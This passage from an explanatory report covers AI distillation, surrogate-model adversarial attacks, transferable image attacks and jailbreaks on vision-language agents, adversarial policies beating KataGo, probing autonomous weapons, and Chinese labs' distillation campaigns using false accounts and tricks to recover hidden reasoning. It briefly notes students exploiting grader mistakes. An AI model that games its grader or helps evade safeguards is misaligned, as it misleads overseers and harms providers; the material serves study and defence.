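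The main limit is that many American companies hide their models' traces. Google at first showed users the traces of its Gemini models, and Lambert thinks it probably stopped because it feared distillation. Hiding traces is not complete protection, because some prompts still trick models into revealing their reasoning, according to CNAS. Developers can also train a reasoning model without a teacher's traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by reinforcement learning alone. Its reasoning was harder to read, and DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples when it trained R1.

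A developer can use a stronger model to clean its training data. The model can identify duplicates and junk before pre-training, and look for subtle mistakes in worked solutions before fine-tuning. It may process many tokens for each one the developer keeps. Lambert considers most distillation fairly harmless processing of this kind, and notes that many different models can do it, although one is usually best. Losing access to a particular model would therefore do less damage to data cleaning than to other kinds of distillation. Cleaning can't add a skill that is missing from the developer's data, but the developer can combine it with synthetic data to fill the gap.

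The stronger model can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check whether a sum is right, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether the student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any features. A weak grader would reward bad work. Even a good grader makes mistakes, and a student trained for long enough may learn to exploit them instead of solving the problem.

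Remote grading is awkward because training has to wait for the verdicts. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, but Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that the verdicts fed directly into a training run, because the requests were spread across so many accounts. A developer could instead collect verdicts in advance and train its own grader on them. *JudgeStealer* (2026) examines this kind of copying, which targets a model's ability to judge.

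A teacher model can also contribute only so much to reinforcement learning. The student gets a useful signal only if it sometimes solves the problem, so fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can help by bringing harder problems within its reach. After that, the student has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating those attempts uses most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's answers cannot replace them. A developer that gets its examples and grades from a rival's model therefore still needs enough chips to run its own model on the problems many times.

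## Using probes and surrogate models to find weaknesses

An attacker may train a copy of a model only to find ways to break the original, unlike a company that distills a rival's model to gain its abilities. This copy, called a surrogate model, can be much worse than the original at its task, as long as the inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the original.

### How a surrogate works

The attacker sends the target some inputs, records the answers and trains a stand-in on them. Because the attacker has the stand-in's weights, they can calculate how to alter an input so that the stand-in misclassifies it. They then try the altered input on the target, which often misclassifies it too, because models trained on the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between, say, trucks and buses.

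A simple case shows why the attacker needs weights. Suppose a logistic regression looks for trucks in pictures of 784 pixels, with a weight *w*ᵢ for the brightness *x*ᵢ of each pixel:

*z* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*

The higher *z* is, the higher the probability the model assigns to the image being a truck. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction lowers *z*. Together, the shifts lower *z* by *ε* Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 and each pixel shifts by a tenth of the full brightness range, *z* falls by 7.84. If *z* started at 4, the model's probability for a truck drops from 98 percent to 2 percent. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change *z* by only about 0.3.

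In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried the method on models hosted by three companies, using only the labels the models returned. One was a digit recognizer hosted by MetaMind that was 95 percent accurate. The researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad and had the model label them. They then doubled the set six times, to 6,400 images, by adding altered versions chosen to show where the model's answers change. The resulting stand-in read only 67 percent of test digits correctly, but the MetaMind model misread 79 percent of the digits altered to fool the stand-in. When the researchers built a stand-in from 150 standard test images instead, this rose to 84 percent.

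Models hosted by Amazon and Google were easier to fool. After 800 queries each, Amazon's model misclassified 96 percent of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 89 percent. These rates are high for so few queries, but the researchers let each pixel change by up to 30 percent of the full range, which a person would notice, though the digit would still be legible. The researchers had also trained the target models themselves through the companies' services. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's ready-made image recognition, trained on the company's own data, was a separate product.

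An attacker can also use the stand-in to get around a type of defense that makes a model's answers insensitive to very small changes. Even with the weights of a model defended this way, the attacker can't find a useful direction to push the pixels in. But the stand-in has no such defense, so the attacker can find a direction there, and Papernot and colleagues showed that it still worked on the target. Training the target on heavily altered digits helped more. The attack then succeeded 1.3 percent of the time at the strength used in training, and 10 percent of the time at a slightly greater strength.

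### Transfer to current models

Recent experiments test whether this still works on models that accept both images and text. The attackers in these experiments usually start from public models instead of training a surrogate on the target's answers.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes altered images meant to make AI agents ignore a price limit. Images made using one public model as the surrogate fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o 13 or 16 percent of the time, depending on which surrogate was used. Images made to fool two public models at once succeeded 41 percent of the time, and adding more models raised this only to 45 percent. A change that fools two different models probably exploits a weakness they share, which the target is more likely to have too.

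They may share an image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. In the same experiments, the attack succeeded 82 percent of the time against CLIP, a widely used public encoder, and between 39 and 52 percent against three others. These figures are rounded and preliminary, but the gap is large.

In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), models had to decide whether a caption matched a picture. Three existing attacks, all built on one open model, fooled three small open models between 50 and 91 percent of the time. The smaller versions of GPT-5 resisted better than those of GPT-4.1. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also finds commercial models harder to fool, because they differ more from the surrogates. Using several surrogates and varying the images made the attacks more effective, even against GPT-5.4. Transfer failed almost completely in *Toward Universal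 and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), where images built on a much smaller model left GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about as resistant as before, or more so.

These rates suggest that an attacker gains a lot from having a model closely related to the target, or several models that each resemble it a little. Because the rates come from different tasks, they do not show whether models are getting safer overall.

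### The Go program that lost to a bad player

An attacker can also look for an adversarial policy, a way of behaving that makes a system fail. The best-studied example comes from Go, a board game where two players place stones to surround territory and capture groups of the opponent's stones by enclosing them.

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could get KataGo's evaluation of any position but had no access to its weights.

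The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer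 hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It doesn't play Go well, and it beats KataGo only because it has learned where KataGo goes wrong.

People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against one and 3.5 percent against another. A person who understands the idea can probably adapt it to an unfamiliar opponent's replies better than the adversary can.

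In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08 percent of the program's training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the same network when the network examined about 4,000 positions per move.

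In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two repairs of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary.

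| Repair | Wins by newly trained adversaries | Positions KataGo examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same network, looking further ahead | 27% | 65,536 |
| More such positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| The same network, looking further ahead | 4% (a different adversary won 42% at 65,536) | 4,096 |
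| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the networks did not learn a general defense. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that look almost the same to a human player, and a beginner can learn to avoid all of them. The December 2023 network also had an unrelated weakness. It gave away two stones for no reason, and an adversary that exploited this won 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move.

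Since changing the network's design did not help, the researchers suspect the training method. A program that only plays itself may never meet the positions it misjudges. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on training language models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, reports a related problem in which attacking models trained against a single defender tended to settle on a few tricks. Training them against many defenders made them more inventive, and the defending models became steadily more resistant in tests outside their training. The Go networks also held up against attacks they had already met, so the harder test is to train a new attacker from scratch against the finished model.

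For an armed force, the main obstacle to finding such a weakness would be getting access to the model. The ring adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a single chip, or about 11 days on 200 chips, and it played an enormous number of games against a copy that its makers could run as they liked. A force could do the same if it had recovered the weights of an enemy's model, but not if it had only seen the enemy's drones in flight.

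### Staging situations for an autonomous weapon

An army that has not captured an autonomous weapon can still place objects in front of its sensors and watch how it responds. To learn which features the weapon responds to, the army could change one at a time, for example by setting out plywood trucks with and without a heat source. To find how much of a truck must be hidden to prevent a drone from attacking, it could cover half the truck with a net, then cover more if the drone attacked and less if it did not. If the drone always responded the same way to the same coverage, five trials would narrow the threshold to a range of about 3 percent of the truck's length. Other trials could show the drone's default behavior, such as what it does when there are two identical targets or none.

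A real drone's response varies with the light, the angle and its remaining battery. If five out of ten drones attack a half-covered truck, the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 81 percent. If 50 out of 100 attack, the range is still 40 to 60 percent. Each trial also depends on the enemy sending a drone, and a one-way drone is used up when it attacks. Even the easiest of Papernot's targets took hundreds of queries, so staged trials are better suited to finding coarse rules, such as "it ignores vehicles under trees", than a pattern of pixels.

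The observer may also misread the result. A drone that flies past a plywood truck may have recognized the fake, failed to detect it or already selected another target. CSIS's guess about the markings on the V2U's wings is uncertain for the same reason.

Staging has a counterpart in computer security. In the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, the computer scientist Wenke Lee describes how an attacker can send test traffic toward a network's intrusion detector, note what gets through and work out what the detector accepts as normal. The attacker can then disguise an attack as normal traffic. Air forces used a similar kind of probing when they provoked radar crews into switching on their sets.

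Claims about using these methods against military AI rest more on argument than on evidence. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, suggests reverse engineering an autonomous system's reward function (the measure of success it learned to pursue) to predict and manipulate what it does. It also proposes flooding an enemy's AI with absurd behavior, such as drones that fly like flocks of birds, on the theory that models cope badly with improbable events. The essay gives no field evidence that this works.

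The Go experiments suggest that a strategy must be more than strange to work reliably. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple, odd strategies they had written by hand. One won almost half its games against the original KataGo when playing white, but none did well once the researchers added the rule against early passing. The ring worked because a long search had found it. Absurd behavior can still waste an enemy's time, but an army that wants a reliable effect would have to find out which absurd behavior the system mishandles.

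### Rehearsing against a public model

Armies also use AI for decision support, for example to summarize reports or rank possible targets. Training a large model is expensive, so a force may adapt a public one. An opponent who learns which public model the force used can download it and test it. They could write hundreds of versions of the reports that their own convoy would prompt and see which ones the model marks as urgent. The force using the adapted model would have no record of these tests.

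This is conjecture when applied to armies, but parts of it have support. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. Players did this by using the ring attack against FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

An experiment at RAND, an American research organization that often works for the US military, gives an idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73 percent accuracy. They then attacked it five times, each time with a different assumption about what the attacker knew.

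| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

In this experiment, even an attacker who knew little could ruin the model's performance, so knowing more made little difference. However, the pictures were simple, and the attacker's data closely resembled the owner's. In the tests on GPT-4o, a single unrelated surrogate rarely worked, so a closely related one would presumably help much more there.

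Adapting the model may remove the weakness that the opponent rehearsed exploiting. KataGo's developer stopped the first ring adversary with a tiny share of special training games, but knew which positions to include. A force that trains a public model further on its own reports doesn't know which weaknesses an opponent has found, and may leave them in place. The opponent can't see the force's instructions to the model, its other sources or the officers who check the output. They can therefore learn from a rehearsal which deceptions are worth trying, but not whether one will succeed.

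### RAND's doubts about attacks in the field

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects are less of a danger to the US military than academic research implies. They imagined an American system that uses cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset, and asked how the enemy could counter it.

Most published attacks change the pixels of a digital image. To do that to a military camera's images, an enemy would have to break into the network that carries them, and anyone with that access could do more damage in other ways. The enemy would therefore have to change the physical scene, usually with a printed pattern called an adversarial patch.

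The researchers tested such patches at a remote site with dense foliage and open desert. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the recognition models, which is the best case for an attacker. They attached patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. When they added the patches digitally, the models detected almost nothing. Printed patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

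Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance aircraft flying much higher. They add that a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would still let a video camera identify a vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the model's errors in successive frames are independent. Successive frames look almost alike, so a patch that works in one probably works in the next, and the gaps between identifications could be much longer.

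Simpler methods sometimes worked better than sophisticated attacks. In a test of software that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated adversarial attack cut accuracy from 82 to 70 percent. Adding static instead cut it to 56 percent, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 percent. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar model's detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining brought it back to 56.

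The study compares this contest to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radios and radars. The side that was quickest to notice and replace a defeated device had the advantage. For AI, Zhang and colleagues expect a fix to take days or weeks to develop and hours to install. Noticing the attack may take much longer, since it depends on luck and on how often somebody checks. They argue that an attack won't work for long once the defender notices it, because training a model against a specific example is easy.

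The later Go results support only part of this argument. Retraining stopped the original adversary, but variations on the ring beat three successive KataGo networks over the following year. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defenses, describes the same pattern in image recognition, where each defense addresses particular attacks and researchers then find others. A defender who quickly fixes one example may therefore still have the underlying weakness.

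Newer work also weakens the objection that attackers know too little, since attacks built on public surrogates fooled GPT-4o over 40 percent of the time. It does less to answer the objection about field conditions. An image file or a move in Go reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it, but a patch on a truck has to work through dust, at odd angles and from a distance.

Attack drones fly much closer to their targets than surveillance aircraft do, but that may not help the defender much. If a patch became legible only at 100 feet, a drone diving at 30 meters per second would be about a second from impact. A patch three times as wide would become legible about three seconds before impact, which might be enough to spoil the aim of a drone that steers by its model until it hits.

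The study also leaves out decoys, which can be visible to people and don't need a delicate pattern. A decoy that looks like a truck to a person will often look like one to a model. Zhang and colleagues note that the enemy can collect pictures of the decoys and train its model to ignore them. The enemy gets no such pictures of a vehicle that its model misses.

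## Distillation campaigns against American AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Armies publish little about how they test each other's AI, but American AI companies have publicly accused Chinese rivals of querying their chatbots on a huge scale to train competing models. The accusations now include company names, time periods and counts, so outsiders can check some of them for consistency, although the underlying records remain private.

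### From suspicion to published counts

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people who appeared to be connected with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, then said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

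Three American companies gave details in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers for distillation and had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning traces, CNAS reports, but did not say who was behind it. Anthropic named three laboratories and broke down its total of more than 16 million exchanges:

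| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, programming, image analysis | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
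| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than 1 percent. The accused companies generally reached American models through resellers and networks of false accounts that hid their identities.

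On April 23 the White House science office issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). In it, the office describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, and promises to help American companies defend themselves and to hold those entities accountable. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, distinguished these campaigns from legitimate distillation, which he called a vital part of making open models.

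Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the Chinese internet company that makes the Qwen models, of running a distillation campaign against Claude. In a letter to US senators, Anthropic said Alibaba's laboratory had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

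In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) had been distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

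That month Anthropic also published new counts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven laboratories and gave figures for five. The daily averages below are those figures divided by the number of days, and the first two assume that the traffic ran through all three months.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
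| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The 29 million in the June letter should not be added to this total because the periods overlap. DeepSeek's increase is the most striking, with Anthropic counting about eighty times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as it had attributed to the company in February. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

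The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much training data a company collected. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the replies for training, but Anthropic doesn't give the proportion. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

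### How much text the campaigns collected

AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Anthropic's first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. CNAS concludes that even if the three laboratories had split the tokens from these exchanges equally, each would have had "orders of magnitude" more than DeepSeek used for R1.

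An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning set, so one order of magnitude is closer. And the shares were far from equal. If exchanges were of similar length, the split looks like this:

| Laboratory | Share of 16 million exchanges | Tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.9% | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
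| Moonshot AI | 21% | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 81% | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |

(The percentages come to slightly more than 100 because the three counts add up to about 16.5 million.)

By this count, DeepSeek, whose training set is the basis for the comparison, had collected less than one full set from Claude. R1 came out a year before Anthropic's February announcement, which gives no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges, so DeepSeek may not have used any of them for R1. DeepSeek could have taken much more from OpenAI, whose disclosure contains no comparable count.

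The token estimates are rough. Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange is plausible for long programming sessions but not for a request to grade a short answer. At that rate, the 190 million later exchanges would contain about 2 to 5 trillion tokens, enough for a sizeable pre-training run. The three agencies, which were looking at six companies and four American developers, wrote only of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Taken literally, that is about a thousand tokens per exchange, a tenth of Lambert's lower figure. But "billions" can mean hundreds of billions, and an outsider can't narrow the range much.

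The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so even if DeepSeek had bought all 6.4 billion tokens in R1's set, they would have cost only $64,000. The $5.6 million figure omits the cost of developing the models that produced the data, which other companies had paid.

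### Which models the answers went into

Logs can show who sent a question, but it is harder to establish whether the answer was used to train a particular model. The agencies' advisory has problems on this second point.

It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is based. Most of the twelve did not exist when the original V3 and R1 appeared, but DeepSeek later released new versions under both names, and these could account for more of the list. Each row of the table covers one release and adds the listed models that had become available by then.

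| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed models newly available |
|---|---|---|
| Original V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, possibly "GPT-4 Mini" |
| Updated V3 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| Updated R1 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, "GPT-4 Nano", and Claude Sonnet 4 by six days |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 by about two weeks |
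| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(OpenAI sold no models called exactly GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The agencies probably mean GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4.1 nano.)

Later versions can therefore explain the whole list only if "V3" covers everything up to V3.2. Even then the dates are wrong, since Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, too late for anyone to have distilled them by the middle of that year. Perhaps the agencies merged evidence from several campaigns and listed it under DeepSeek's two best-known names.

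The error matters because DeepSeek owes its reputation to the original R1. For that model, the advisory's list supports at most the use of GPT-4, GPT-4o and a smaller related model. None of these is a reasoning model, and o1, which R1 seemed to match, is missing from the list. DeepSeek may still have distilled o1, as Sacks's remark about OpenAI's models might suggest, but the list is not evidence that it did.

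The entries for Moonshot also raise questions. One of the models it allegedly distilled is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have run without any account. The agencies also state that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then the strongest publicly available Claude model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and K3 was out by August 3, when *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) described the policy debate over its release. That left less than eight weeks, enough time for some late fine-tuning but not for pre-training. Anthropic's September report names only the Opus models in its account of Moonshot's campaign. The only distillation case involving Fable that it mentions is Z.AI's, and it says Z.AI tried the model and gave up because of the safeguards.

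Some of the accused laboratories also used Claude as a programmer, which gave Anthropic evidence that logs of questions would not normally provide. SenseTime's staff had Claude write their distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba's staff used it to develop internal systems for building models. Anthropic could learn from such conversations what a laboratory meant to do with the answers. These conversations make its claim that the answers Alibaba collected went into three versions of Qwen more credible than a count of exchanges alone would.

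Attributing each exchange to a company is less certain. Several laboratories bought access from the same resellers, so some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SenseTime acquired transcripts from data vendors, and these would appear in Anthropic's logs as activity by whoever had asked the questions.

The agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development work, a stronger claim than any of this evidence supports. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. However, a company might run a large campaign to get convenient data that it could replace.

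### Testing a model's answers for its origin

A student model trained on Claude's outputs might show traces of them in its answers. An outsider could look for these traces without seeing anyone's logs, but the available tests have serious weaknesses.

The simplest test for distillation is to ask the model what it is. A model that calls itself Claude was probably trained on a lot of text in which Claude introduces itself. But users have posted many chatbot answers on the web, so a developer can pick up such text without querying the chatbot. A developer can also use a hidden instruction to change what a model says about itself. According to the three agencies, MiniMax used such instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, identify itself as a MiniMax product.

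A tester can instead compare how models phrase things and, better still, which unusual mistakes they share. Two models may both get a sum right independently, but they are less likely to cite the same nonexistent book. Shared mistakes like this suggest fidelity that accuracy would not produce. The tester also needs several unrelated models as a baseline, since models trained on the same web pages will share some mistakes anyway.

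Even a convincing match between two models doesn't show whether one was distilled directly from the other. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distill the result. A third company's model could therefore resemble Claude even if its makers had never queried Claude.

Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude, so a tester who questions one of their services and gets answers that sound like Claude's may be receiving Claude's own answers. DeepSeek forwarded selected requests from people using certain programming tools, so two testers with different software could get contradictory results from the same service. A tester can avoid this by downloading the weights, if the company has published them, and running the model on their own computers. If a model is available only as a service, the tester can't rule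 out forwarding.

Statistical methods can give firmer answers to a narrower question. The 2025 study of model provenance mentioned earlier relies on the fact that models best retain the examples they were trained on last. If a suspect model's retention follows the order of another developer's training examples, coincidence is very unlikely. This works well when somebody has taken a model's weights and trained them further. The signal should be much weaker or absent in a student model that began with its own weights and learned only from a teacher's answers, because it has not been through the teacher's training. The method also requires a record of the original training order, which outsiders rarely have.

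The owner of the teacher model could detect distillation better than an outsider. Anthropic knows which answers it sent to the suspicious accounts. It could compare them with answers to similar questions that Claude wrote but never sent out, and measure the probability that an open-weight suspect model assigns to each set. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the delivered answers, its developer very likely trained on them. Anthropic reported no such test in either of its two disclosures. The test might miss a laboratory that rewrote the answers before training, or used Claude only to grade its own model's work.

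Some observers look at test scores instead. Chinese models come close to American ones in programming and science but lag on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI tests. This could be because programming skill is easier to distill. CNAS considers the pattern equally consistent with Chinese developers putting limited resources into the skills that earn money, and concludes that outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

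### Replies from China

The accused companies have mostly let others reply. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It also had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in June.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the newspaper instead cites Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to kick away the ladder and describes distillation as a common way to compress models. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

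In July, China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and pointed to the short gaps between the release dates of leading American and Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry presumably meant that a copy would take longer to appear. That is a fair point about copying a whole model, but fine-tuning on another model's answers can be quick, and MiniMax took only a day to switch to a new Claude model.

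After the September advisory, the ministry emphasized double standards more. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes it as saying that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the practice is common, and Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the false accounts. Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

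Some people in the Chinese industry have been more forthcoming. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, saying Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and reports that a former ByteDance engineer seemed to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. In November, people familiar with Z.AI's plans said the company was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did not immediately comment. If the source is right, Z.AI had been counting on American models' answers to train GLM-5.5.

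### Whether distillation is theft

American officials and companies often call distillation theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary first published by Lawfare in July, argues that US law mostly does not support that description.

Copyright protects a model's software, but customers see only the model's answers, which copyright does not protect because they have no human author. Patents are also a poor fit, and the leading AI companies have not claimed infringement.

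Trade secret law looks more promising for the companies. It protects valuable information whose owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Sokhansanj argues that an ordinary answer can hardly be a secret when anyone with an account can get it. In the closest precedent, *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website to go ahead. Sokhansanj distinguishes the case because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved copied code. But distillation may resemble *Compulife* more closely than those differences suggest, because anyone could get a single quote from the website too, and the complaint was about taking so many.

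Sokhansanj adds that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full, nonpublic reasoning traces, but says there was no evidence of this. Two months later Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so by finding ways to recover reasoning that Claude normally shows only in summary. If that is correct, the companies took information that Anthropic was actively hiding, which meets Sokhansanj's condition. Federal trade secret law permits reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and opening accounts under false names looks very much like misrepresentation. Anthropic would still have to show that the traces were valuable because they were secret. The argument would not extend to the ordinary answers that make up the rest of what the companies collected.

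Sokhansanj suggested that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might be no more than what every AI company does. That explanation is difficult to apply to the September count of 12 million exchanges in two weeks.

Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, fits the conduct better. Breaking a website's terms of service is not normally enough to violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a violation depends on whether users entered parts of a system that were closed to them, not on why they wanted the information. A company that returns under a false identity after Anthropic has cut it off is in a weaker position. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's details to get protected records from a public website.

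The opposing case depends little on whether distillation counts as theft. The article in Just Security accepts that whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is a novel question, and finds the hacking law a more direct fit. But because prosecutors can rarely bring people in China before an American court, it recommends national security measures, which require less proof. The government would begin with export restrictions on the laboratories, then impose limited sanctions, including on individual engineers and account resellers. It would cut the laboratories off from the American financial system only if they continued. The article justifies these measures on the grounds that capabilities taken from American models may reach the Chinese military.

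Critics find this complaint odd coming from companies that trained their own models on other people's writing. Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that authors can sue American AI companies in American courts, and that the government has a security interest whether or not the companies did anything wrong. This is a reasonable defense of sanctions but a weaker defense of calling distillation theft.

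Sokhansanj's main worry is that a new property right in a model's answers would also let a company stop American competitors and open-model developers from learning from those answers. Penalties for false accounts would not have that effect, and they would cover most of what matters in the conduct that Anthropic describes.

### Bills and sanctions

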